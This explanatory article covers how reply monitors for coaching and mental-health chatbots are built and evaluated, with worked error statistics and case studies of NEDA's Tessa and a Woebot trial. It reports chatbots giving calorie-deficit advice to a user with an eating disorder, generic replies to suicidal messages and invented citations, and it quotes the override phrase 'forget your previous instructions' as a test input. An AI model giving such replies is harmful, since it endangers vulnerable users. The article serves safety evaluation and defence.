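# Checking each reply of a coaching chatbot for harm, guideline breaches and drift off topic

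## What a reply monitor does and how its errors are counted

A coaching chatbot is a program that talks with people, in writing or aloud, to help them exercise more, look after their health or feel better. Older chatbots picked their replies from sentences that designers had written in advance. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce an answer piece by piece, so their designers cannot read the answers beforehand. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 of these newer chatbots. The failures it lists include one chatbot that answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and another that cited articles that do not exist.

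The developers of those 21 chatbots mostly worked on the model itself. Twelve teams trained it further on selected material such as counselling dialogues, and nine reported using carefully written instructions. A smaller group added a monitor, a separate program that judges a message and returns a verdict. Some monitors are guard models, which are language models trained specifically for this job. Others are LLM judges, which are general language models that grade a text against written criteria they are given. All monitors sometimes flag a good reply or pass a bad one, and an operator needs to know how often.

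### The path of one message

Suppose a user of a chatbot that coaches office workers to walk more writes that her chest went tight halfway up a hill, and asks what to do next time. The operator's software combines her message with the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on the coach's role, scope and manner. The language model uses all of this to generate a draft reply. A monitor reads the draft, usually together with the user's message, and the software sends the draft if the monitor flags no problem.

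If a draft fails the check, the software can ask the model to rewrite it or replace it with a text that a person wrote in advance. It can also hand the conversation to a person. The developers of Clare R, one of the chatbots in the review, deliberately set their filter to flag too much and had people review what it flagged. Clinicians supervised every reply from the therapy chatbot Therabot and stepped in thirteen times, for instance to correct inappropriate medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could read every exchange in a large service and suggest using monitors to pick out the risky ones for human review.

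How much a monitor can prevent depends on when it runs. A check on the user's message runs before the model starts its reply, so it can stop the model from replying at all. In one assistant from the review, software that detected a high-risk topic bypassed ChatGPT and sent prewritten replies with the details of crisis lines. But because such a check doesn't cover the model's reply, it can miss a dangerous answer to an ordinary question about a hill.

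A check on the finished draft covers the whole reply and can keep any fault it detects from reaching the user, if the operator holds the draft back until the check is done. The user has to wait for this, so many chatbots instead display the text while the model is still producing it. This creates what Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call an exposure window, when the user may already be reading unsafe text. A verdict at the end of generation cannot undo that exposure, as *PGuard* (2026) also points out.

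Some monitors therefore work during generation. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds the model's output in a buffer and displays each sentence only after the monitor has cleared the text up to that point. Meanwhile, the model is already producing the next sentence. The monitor checks whole sentences because checking after every token (a word or a piece of one) means judging fragments, which gives unstable verdicts. Averaged over five test sets, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe replies.

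Kavumba and colleagues instead trained a monitor to estimate, from the opening of a reply, how harmful the likely continuations are. The largest version flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies in time, flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. A flag counted as in time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, so without a buffer a user could have read that sentence.

A check that runs after a reply is sent, say overnight, cannot stop that reply from reaching the user. It can still lead to a correction or a phone call, and it can help the operator see which instructions need changing. Whether such a catch counts as a success depends on how success is defined. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, a paper on fraud with faked voices and faces, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose a prevention rate that gives no credit for a warning that comes after the victim has complied.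 The same rule would suit advice that a user can act on within a minute.

A monitor's position on the path also does not determine how much of the conversation it receives. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signals of risk can be spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk. A monitor that receives one reply at a time cannot detect such signals, whatever its position.

### Harm, guidelines and topic

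Suppose the operator of the walking coach has written three instructions. The coach must keep to walking and the daily routine around it, ask before giving advice unless the user has requested it, and never name a diagnosis. A reply can then go wrong in three largely unrelated ways.

The coach tells the woman with the tight chest to hold her pace when the tightness comes and to add a second hill on Friday. This is harmful, since chest tightness on exertion can be a sign of heart trouble. Yet the reply is about walking, gives advice she had asked for, and names no diagnosis.

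Another user mentions that he managed only two walks this week. The coach tells him to walk for fifteen minutes after lunch on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The plan is sensible and on topic, but he had not asked for one and the coach did not ask him first, so the reply breaks a coaching guideline.

A third user asks the coach for help with a job application, and it writes her a decent opening paragraph. The reply harms nobody, but it is off topic.

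A monitor built for one of these faults can be useless for the others. Harm monitors usually come with a fixed list of categories. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), a family of Polish guard models, uses five: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime, and self-harm, which includes encouragement of eating disorders. The advice about the second hill fits none of them. A guideline monitor needs the operator's rules in its input, and to check the rule about asking first, it also needs the preceding messages.

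An off-topic monitor needs the system prompt, because a text can be off topic only in relation to a set task. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, define this fault as irrelevance to the domain or scope in the system prompt. Their classifier judges a user message paired with the system prompt; a reply monitor would judge the chatbot's reply instead. Their example is a chatbot for healthcare policy that writes computer code on request. They note that off-topic requests may be benign and still carry a compliance risk, for example when the chatbot gives legal or medical advice. If the system prompt is as loose as "chat about anything", "off topic" loses most of its meaning.

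How much the three faults overlap depends on the operator's written rules. If the operator adds a rule that the chatbot must tell anyone with chest symptoms to see a doctor, the hill reply is both harmful and a guideline breach. If the limit to walking is a coaching guideline, the job application reply is both off topic and a guideline breach. An operator who wants separate counts has to decide beforehand which category each fault belongs in.

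### Four outcomes and a threshold

Suppose the walking coach produces 20,000 replies in a month, and 1% of them are bad by the operator's chosen test. A monitor flags 95% of the bad replies and mistakenly flags 2% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 190 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 200 |
| Good replies | 396 (false alarms) | 19,404 (rightly passed) | 19,800 |
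| Total | 586 | 19,414 | 20,000 |

The usual measures are all fractions from this table. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of bad replies that the monitor flags, 190 of 200, or 95%. The miss rate is the share of bad replies that it doesn't flag, 10 of 200, or 5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags, 396 of 19,800, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are actually bad, 190 of 586, or about 32%.

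Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98% here, but it is of little use because a program that never flags anything would reach 99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise warns that a model for predicting rare events can be 99% accurate and detect none of them.

Most monitors compute a score for each reply and flag the reply if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad replies but also flags more good ones. Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for the crime category in their smaller guard model. According to them, this correction alone lowered the false-alarm rate on real user prompts from 1.20% to 0.63% and raised precision on those prompts from 67% to 78%. It also lowered recall from 70% to 56% on a test set that consists almost entirely of prompts about crime. Which setting is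 better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. An operator still has to choose a threshold to run the monitor, which the AUROC does not determine.

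A threshold that works on one body of text can fail badly on another. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a threshold set on a collection of attacks flagged all 120 ordinary conversations. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports the same problem with another Polish classifier of user prompts. The paper's main test set is 97% crime-related, and thresholds fitted to it flagged "crime" on every safe input. On that set, a program that answers "crime" to everything would score 0.91 out of 1 on a common measure combining precision and recall. A test set with hardly any safe messages cannot measure false alarms, so the thresholds for a walking coach need to be set using ordinary talk about walking.

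### Why most alarms can be false

The low precision in the table comes from the base rate, the share of all messages that are bad before any monitoring. Call it b, and write R for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Out of N replies, bN are bad and the monitor catches bRN of them. The other (1 − b)N are good and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the caught replies divided by everything flagged, and N cancels:

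precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f)

With b = 0.01, R = 0.95 and f = 0.02 this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 32%. Keep the monitor exactly as it is and change only the base rate, again for 20,000 replies:

| Base rate | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,500 | 200 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,900 | 360 | 84% |
| 1% | 190 | 396 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 400 | 5% |

Developers often test monitors on sets where a third or a half of the messages are bad, as in the rows near the top of this table. Bad messages are rarer in live services, as in the rows towards the bottom. Expecting a monitor to be as precise in a live service as it was on the test set is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in 1980.

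The relevant messages can be very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages in its general chatbot contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% indicate possible psychosis or mania. These figures measure distress rather than faulty replies, and a mood coach would presumably see more distress. Because such messages are so rare, OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, much as an accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

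The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would raise the precision of the walking coach's monitor more than catching more bad replies would. If the monitor caught every bad reply, precision would rise from 32% to 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. Results from Wróbel and colleagues fit this. On 3,000 prompts from actual users, their smaller model had a precision of 77.65% and a false-alarm rate of 0.63%, while a rival of the same size had 31.55% and 4.70%. These rates imply about 65 correct flags for each model, but about 19 false alarms for theirs and 141 for the rival. People labelled only the flagged prompts, so recall on this set is unknown.

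A monitor with a high AUROC can still have low precision when the cases it looks for are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines monitors for AI systems that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set for 80% recall, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Another, with an AUROC of 0.936, had a precision of 24% and fell short of the intended recall. The paper also found that precision depends as much on the mix of benign cases as on the base rate. Three of the monitors flagged "hard negatives", benign cases that are difficult to tell from attacks, more often than ordinary benign cases. A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore also varies with the cases it checks. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity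 and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can vary with the study population.

Whether 32% is bad depends on what happens to the flagged replies. If a person reads them, she checks about three to find one real fault, which many services could manage. If the software rewrites them automatically, it slightly changes 396 good replies a month, probably with little harm. If it replaces each one with a crisis-line notice, 396 people who asked about everyday things such as shoes or rain get a message meant for someone in danger.

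### False alarms over a whole conversation

A user meets the monitor many times. The chance that one good reply escapes a false alarm is 1 − f, and the chance that n good replies all escape is that number multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of at least one false alarm in the conversation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For f = 2% and n = 20 this is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, so a 2% rate per reply affects about a third of 20-reply conversations.

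The multiplication assumes that false alarms are independent, so that one on a reply does not change the chance of one on the next. This is doubtful in coaching. If a user with a bad knee mentions pain in message after message, a monitor that is too sensitive to mentions of pain will repeatedly flag the replies to her but not those to other users. With an average of 0.4 false alarms per conversation, the share of conversations affected could be anywhere from 2%, if each of those had twenty, to 40%, if none had more than one. It is 33% only if false alarms are independent. Counting flagged conversations directly avoids this assumption. *Stateful Guardrails* does this with about 1,000 ordinary chats, of which two settings of one of its monitors flagged 11.6% and 20.0%.

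The same calculation applies when an operator runs several checks on one message. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots with seven layers of defence, puts the combined false-alarm rate at 7.8% if the layers err independently and each can block a query. It calls that rate unacceptable for a public service and estimates about 2.6% after changes to the architecture. Both figures are based on estimates from the literature, not on a trial. If the layers make the same mistakes, they would produce fewer false alarms than the formula predicts, but the extra layers would also catch little that the others miss.

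A monitor that checks a reply sentence by sentence has several chances to make a mistake. Yu and colleagues count a safe reply as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any sentence. By that count, WildGuard, a public guard model, flagged 5.7% of the safe replies in one test set and 45% in another. The second set includes the replying model's written-out reasoning as well as its answers.

### When a test finds no failures

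Developers sometimes report that a chatbot or a monitor made no errors in testing. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n when n is larger than about 30. This result, known as the rule of three, approximates the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. For example, 300 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

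In one evaluation reviewed by Olisaeloka and colleagues, Woebot's developers tested their chatbot on up to 42 invented users and observed no violations of their rules. By the rule of three, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 7% (3/42), so the test could well have missed a fault that affects one such user in twenty.

When estimating a monitor's miss rate, n is the number of bad replies tested. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of bad replies, a tester needs 300 of them, and the monitor must flag every one. If 1% of live replies are bad, collecting that many means labeling around 30,000. Testers therefore write bad replies themselves or provoke the model into producing them, but the bound then holds only for bad replies of that sort. Replies from the same conversation are also not independent, so 300 replies from ten conversations amount to far fewer than 300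 separate trials.

The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "no adverse effects" claim to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the study followed and for how long. By that standard, the evidence on mental-health chatbots is weak. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events, and that none defined what counted as one.

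### When labellers agree

All the rates so far require someone to sort the replies into good and bad. Researchers usually have two or more people label the same replies and report how often they agree. When faults are rare, agreement can be high even if the labelers disagree about which replies are faulty, because they agree on the many good ones.

Suppose two people label the same 1,000 replies and each marks ten as bad. If five of the ten are the same replies, the two labellers agree on 990 of the 1,000, or 99%. If none are the same, they still agree on 980, or 98%. Two people who each marked ten replies at random would also agree on about 98%.

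Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is about 0.49 for the labellers with five replies in common and −0.01 for those with none.

Some researchers criticise kappa because it drops when one outcome is much more common than the other, even if the labellers are just as careful. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* identifies this as a problem when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, and recommends a different statistic, Gwet's AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of their diagnoses of one personality disorder, but the lowest kappa was 0.565, while the lowest AC1 was 0.757.

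AC1 seems the wrong fix when bad replies are rare. It estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of replies that the labellers mark as bad. When q is 1%, this is about 0.02, so AC1 subtracts almost nothing for chance. The two labellers who never picked the same bad reply would score 0.98. Of the replies that at least one labeller marked as bad, the share that both marked is a simpler figure and more useful to an operator. Here those shares are five out of fifteen and none out of twenty.

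OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged its models' responses in mental-health conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These were serious cases, in which undesirable responses were probably far from rare. If the clinicians rejected about half of the responses, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. That is almost the same as the kappa for the two labellers who agreed 99% of the time.

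When labellers disagree, someone has to decide what counts as bad. Wróbel and colleagues gathered seven or eight ratings per text on average, and counted a text as harmful in a category if at least 60% of its raters had said so. With an 80% threshold, fewer texts would have counted as harmful, and the same model would have had a different recall, precision and false-alarm rate.

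## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss advice

Whether a reply is bad can also depend on who receives it. On 30 May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it had taken down its chatbot Tessa, which had been telling users how to lose weight. The advice would have been ordinary on most health websites, but NEDA's served people who had an eating disorder or were at risk of one.

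### From prewritten answers to generated ones

Researchers at several universities, including Washington University and Stanford, built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. According to the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), they wrote a decision tree of answers to questions people might ask about body image, weight and food, and the program could not go beyond it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* reports that they tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women. NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already had one. Cass, a company that makes mental-health chatbots, ran the software for free.

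Later in 2022 Cass added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the feature was part of a systems upgrade covered by the contract with NEDA, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

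Both organisations had first given different accounts. In a statement to Cheddar for *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that the chatbot had been "hacked" over the weekend. In the Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), Rauws said that some of his company's chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them. In the newspaper's later article, he confirmed that it was.

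### What Tessa told its users

In late May 2023, news outlets reported that NEDA was closing its helpline and replacing the staff with Tessa. NEDA confirmed the closure but denied that the chatbot was a replacement. Sharon Maxwell, an eating-disorder consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder herself since childhood, decided to try Tessa.

Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* gives two of her questions. She asked for tips on healthy eating habits, and then whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa said yes and recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, to lose one or two pounds a week. It also suggested that she track calories, weigh herself regularly and measure her body fat with skinfold calipers, though it warned against rapid weight loss and advised her to consult a professional.

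Maxwell posted about the conversation and sent NEDA screenshots. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that the charity announced the withdrawal less than 24 hours later, saying on Instagram that Tessa may have given information that was "harmful and unrelated to the program". Alexis Conason, an eating-disorder psychologist, had meanwhile tested Tessa and received the same weekly weight-loss target. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all its content.

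An earlier warning came in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation. Tessa had told her to choose a healthy snack such as fruit over an "unhealthy" one such as chips. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, said her team had not written it. If Rauws is right, switching off the generative feature would not have prevented that reply.

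Cass later counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, according to Thompson. That is 0.1%, or perhaps 0.2% of the replies if users wrote half the messages. The figure depends on what Cass counted as unhealthy. It is also weak evidence about an ordinary week, because many of that weekend's users were deliberately asking about weight loss. Still, at a base rate of 0.1%, only about one in twenty flags from the walking coach's monitor would be correct.

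Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to the charity. That claim is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of safety, because users who think the diet advice is good have no reason to complain.

### Why a general harm filter would probably pass the advice

General guard models such as Qwen3Guard are designed to flag content that would harm almost anyone. Advice to lose one or two pounds a week does not seem to fit that description. Doctors told the Wall Street Journal that such advice could be considered generally safe for people who need to lose weight for health reasons, but was not appropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. Even a filter with a category for encouraging eating disorders could pass it, because it reads like ordinary dieting advice. This is an inference from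 the wording, as the news reports describe no such test.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls a reply of this kind a "user-specific unsafe response", meaning one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group. A monitor can't easily detect such replies without information about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared evaluators with and without that information. Those without it gave higher safety scores, especially when the user was highly vulnerable. Adding realistic amounts of the information to the user's prompt narrowed the gap only slightly.

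Maxwell mentioned her eating disorder, so a monitor that read her question along with the reply would have had a clear warning sign. Many users give no such sign, and some do not see their behaviour as a problem. In *Safer for Whom?* (2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three language models. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models were given only the question as when they were also given a short description of the user. The replies were also much less cautious for users who gave a high body mass index than for those who gave a low one, although people of any size can have an eating disorder.

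NEDA knew whom the website was for, so it could forbid calorie targets and weight-loss advice in every conversation without working out which users were vulnerable. Thompson told Vice that the advice was "against our policies and core beliefs" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). Tessa's advice therefore breached a guideline, and a monitor with that guideline in its input could look for such breaches without diagnosing anyone.

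Such a monitor can still be too lenient. Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude grade replies against detailed criteria for eating-disorder risk, and compared 628 of its ratings with a clinician's. The two agreed in 74% of cases, while Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician in 18% and higher in 7%. The comparison is flawed, however, because it used only one clinician, who saw the replies without the questions, while Claude had both.

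Disclaimers can make a bad reply look better than it is. Rauws cited them as a safeguard, and Tessa did recommend seeing a healthcare provider. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes replies that open with such a warning and then give unsafe advice. Under the criteria Wang and colleagues used, a disclaimer earns no credit if harmful advice follows.

### The safety layer proposed in 2025

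Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose a set of checks that an operator could place around a chatbot like this one. It begins with a strict system prompt that forbids weight-loss advice, calorie targets and similar content. The checks then run in this order:

1. A word-level gate compares the user's message with a list of banned terms and patterns, and blocks or reroutes a message that matches.
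2. A language model applies the written policy. In the cheapest version, the model that writes the answer also judges it, in a single call.
3. The model returns a structured verdict in JSON, a text format that software can read reliably. It has a field for the answer, a field that marks it as safe or unsafe, and a list of violations. For a request such as a 1,200-calorie meal plan, the answer field should be empty.
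4. The software holds the answer back until it has read the verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", or the software cannot read it, the user never sees the answer.
5. A final scan searches the held answer for calorie figures, weigh-ins and other banned content, even if the verdict was "safe". If the scan finds any, the software sends a refusal or passes the case to a person.

The model gives its verdict after the answer so that it can consider the whole answer. But a model that recommends a calorie deficit in its answer may then fail to flag it. Reddy and Reddy recommend a judge from a different model family for this reason, though that requires a second call. In the single-call version, only the word-level checks are independent of the model.

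Those checks are fast and easy to explain, but crude. The paper gives three example patterns. One matches "lose weight" and "cut weight", another matches words such as "deficit", "restrict", "weigh-in" and "BMI", and the third matches a number followed by "calories" or an abbreviation of it. Neither of Maxwell's two questions matches any of them, because she wrote "weight loss" and not "lose weight". A user who writes "I restrict all day and binge at night" would trigger the gate, although she is describing the problem the service exists to help with. The full list is longer and would catch more, but it would probably also raise more false alarms like this.

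Scanning replies for diet vocabulary has a similar problem. Pucci and colleagues found such words in nearly every reply in which three small language models gave users what they asked for. Yet when the question was neutral, a clinician judged between 68% and 96% of the advice safe, depending on the model. The researchers' word lists include common foods and cooking methods, so scanning with them would flag almost every acceptable reply about food. A list limited to calorie figures and weigh-ins would do better.

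### When the check itself fails

A monitor sometimes returns no usable verdict because it times out, crashes or produces garbled text. The operator has to decide in advance whether the system will then send the chatbot's reply anyway (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). Reddy and Reddy choose to withhold it.

Suppose the monitor fails on 100 of the walking coach's 20,000 monthly replies, and 1% of replies are bad. If the failures are random, failing closed withholds about 99 good replies to stop one bad one. But failures are often not random, so failing closed may stop more bad replies than that. A long or confusing conversation, for example, may be more likely both to break the monitor and to produce a bad reply. Failing closed also makes an outage obvious at once, whereas a system that fails open may run unmonitored for hours without anyone noticing, because the chatbot seems to work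 normally.

The harm from failing closed depends on what the user gets instead. An error message is a nuisance to someone asking about shoes but could be dangerous for someone in crisis. Tessa's operators had a good fallback, because they could have sent the researchers' prewritten answers in place of any generated answer that had not passed the check. For a service with vulnerable users, failing closed with a fallback like this seems the better choice. It doesn't help when a working monitor wrongly labels a harmful reply "safe".

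### How Reddy and Reddy tested it

The test used 100 prompts that a language model had written, 50 of them unsafe and 50 safe. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, wrote the answers and also served as the judge. Reddy and Reddy counted how many unsafe prompts each setup blocked at any stage:

| Setup | Unsafe prompts blocked, of 50 | Tokens used, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 2 | 1.0 |
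| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.4 |
| Word-level gate on the prompt | 26 | 1.0 |
| Judge reads the prompt | 50 (47 in the text) | 2.1 |
| Judge reads the draft answer | 50 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 50 | 1.5 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many prompts were blocked by the judge that reads the prompt. The number is 50 in its table but 47 in its text, which says the three missed prompts were harmless-looking questions that led to harmful answers.

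The single-call version missed none of the 50 prompts, but by the rule of three its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The larger gap is the lack of results on false alarms. Reddy and Reddy recorded how many safe prompts each setup flagged but do not report the numbers, and they acknowledge that the test does not estimate precision on safe prompts. A program that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50, as would a model that never produced a readable verdict, because the system blocks whenever it can't read one.

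The test cannot support the abstract's claim that a safeguard like this "could have prevented the incident", because it did not include Tessa's replies or the software that generated them. The paper also describes Tessa as a scripted chatbot, which Cass's account contradicts. Most of the unsafe prompts were clear-cut, whereas Maxwell began by asking about healthy eating habits. None of the six setups includes the final scan, which might have been the most useful part. The scan would have stopped the calorie advice as Maxwell reported it on the word "deficit" alone. It would probably have missed the reply about fruit and chips, which contains none of the example terms.

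Someone would also have had to install the layer. NEDA believed Tessa could only send prewritten answers, so it had no obvious reason to pay for a program that checks generated ones.

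## The Woebot trial: a tightly scripted chatbot with checks before and after the model

Woebot Health, a company in San Francisco, deliberately added generated text to its scripted chatbot, Woebot, with checks before and after the model that writes it. NEDA, by contrast, did not know that its scripted chatbot could generate text. Woebot leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their negative thoughts. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of the version with generated text.

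In October 2023 the trial enrolled 160 American adults who had never used Woebot. It excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. For two weeks, 81 participants used the version with generated text and 79 used a fully scripted version with the same features.

The generated text came from text-davinci-003 and, in one exercise, text-curie-001. OpenAI withdrew both models in January 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared, and newer models have replaced them. The trial's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot built today would fail, but an operator could still copy the arrangement of checks. Woebot Health never used generated replies outside its studies, and it retired the app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

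### One message through the pipeline

Even in the new version, a script controlled the conversation. Woebot asked how the user felt and what the problem was, summed it up and asked whether the summary was right. Then it moved on to an exercise, such as challenging a negative thought. The language model wrote only 2,207 replies, about 27 per user, while users had an average of 267 exchanges with Woebot. If each exchange contained one message from Woebot, about nine in ten of its messages were prewritten.

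Suppose Woebot asks a user what is on her mind, and she types that her boss shouted at her again. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, first checks her message for concerning language. Its developers trained it on messages labelled by people, who marked a message as concerning if the user expressed "clear intent to harm themselves or others" or mentioned having recently done so. If the classifier flags a message, the software does not send it to a language model. Woebot asks whether the user would like a list of helplines, and then offers exercises to use in the moment (Woebot Health, 2024). Nobody at the company reads flagged messages in real time.

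The second check is also run on her message and tests whether it is on topic. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developers trained it further on pairs of a Woebot question and a user's response, each labelled as on or off topic. Unrelated questions, gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" counted as off topic, while requests for help and recognisable typos such as "maybr" counted as on topic. When the check flags a message, Woebot steers the user back to the question. This test is narrower than the one Chua and colleagues built, which compares a message with the whole system prompt.

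If her message passes both checks, the software puts it into a prompt with five rules for the language model:

- Give no medical advice.
- Never name a diagnosis.
- Avoid offensive language, even when quoting the user.
- Do not answer off-topic questions, though explaining a request to a confused user is allowed.
- If you cannot answer, apologise and repeat the request.

Two more checks took place before the user saw a reply. Microsoft, which hosted the models, ran a content filter on both the prompt and the draft reply, with categories such as hate, sexual violence and self-harm. Woebot Health's software then checked that the draft had the required format and contained no banned words. Campellone and colleagues do not explain what the user saw if a draft failed.

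*AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) mentions another safeguard, a limit on the number of turns. It says the limit helps keep interactions with the model short and targeted, which also leaves the model little chance to drift off topic.

The output checks are the weak point. The rules against diagnosis and medical advice are the ones most specific to a mental-health coach, but they appear only in the prompt, and no later step was designed to check whether the model had obeyed them. If the model had told the user that she had an anxiety disorder, the content filter would probably have had no category for that. The last check would have stopped the reply only if it contained a word on the company's banned list, which has not been published.

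The script let users catch one kind of error, because Woebot asked them whether it had understood their problem. Users of the generative version confirmed its summary in 286 of 292 cases, compared with 178 of 258 in the scripted version. In the generative version's other six cases, the user could object before Woebot chose an exercise based on a misunderstanding.

### The review of 2,207 replies

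After the trial, members of the study team read every generated reply. Two people judged each one, and the trial's principal investigator settled disagreements. A reply passed if it gave no advice, made no diagnosis, used no offensive language and did not answer an off-topic question. All 2,207 passed, and on that basis the abstract describes the guardrails as "100% successful".

The reviewers also noted four replies that broke none of the rules but were undesirable. Three came from one session, in which a user wrote in Spanish and Woebot answered in Spanish. Campellone and colleagues count these three as passes in their results, but in their limitations section they call them "3 instances of a guardrail break" that posed no safety risk. The replies may well have been harmless, but a change of language can weaken the checks. A list of banned English words does not match Spanish ones, and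 a classifier trained on English messages may miss a Spanish user's mention of self-harm.

The fourth reply went to a user who had written only that they felt "hungover". Woebot answered that this often comes from drinking too much, which can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Most people would find that friendly, but to someone who drinks to cope with low mood, it makes the drinking sound like a good thing. Woebot had no information about which kind of user it was answering. Tessa's diet advice had the same problem, but Tessa's operator knew that its users were at risk.

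The hangover reply passed because it contains no advice, diagnosis or offensive language, and it stays on topic. Gallagher and Srinivasan write that Woebot "was designed to not make assumptions", a principle that covers this reply, but neither the five prompt rules nor the four review criteria include it. A new rule about alcohol would catch the next reply of this kind, but not a cheerful remark about skipping meals. A broader criterion, such as whether a clinician would have been content to send the reply, would cover both, though reviewers would probably agree on it less often. The reviewers recorded this reply only because they could note problems outside the four criteria, and other operators could let their reviewers do the same.

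The review's four criteria cover advice, diagnosis, offence and topic, but they also leave out whether a reply is true. The review therefore cannot support Campellone and colleagues' conclusion that no safety-related "hallucination" occurred, meaning a false statement that the model presents as fact. It also cannot support Woebot Health's broader claim, in an earlier preview of the results, that there were no hallucinations at all.

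Outsiders cannot easily check the review. Campellone and colleagues all worked for Woebot Health at the time, the company paid for the trial, and the data are confidential. The team does not report how often the two reviewers disagreed before the principal investigator decided. The trial's registry entry, as copied in MedPath's *Participant Satisfaction With the BUILD Mobile Application*, lists only user satisfaction as an outcome, so it doesn't show when the team set its pass criteria.

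### How low the failure rate could be

If the review is accurate, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at 3/2,207, or about 0.14% per reply. At that limit, the walking coach would send about 27 bad replies among its 20,000 each month.

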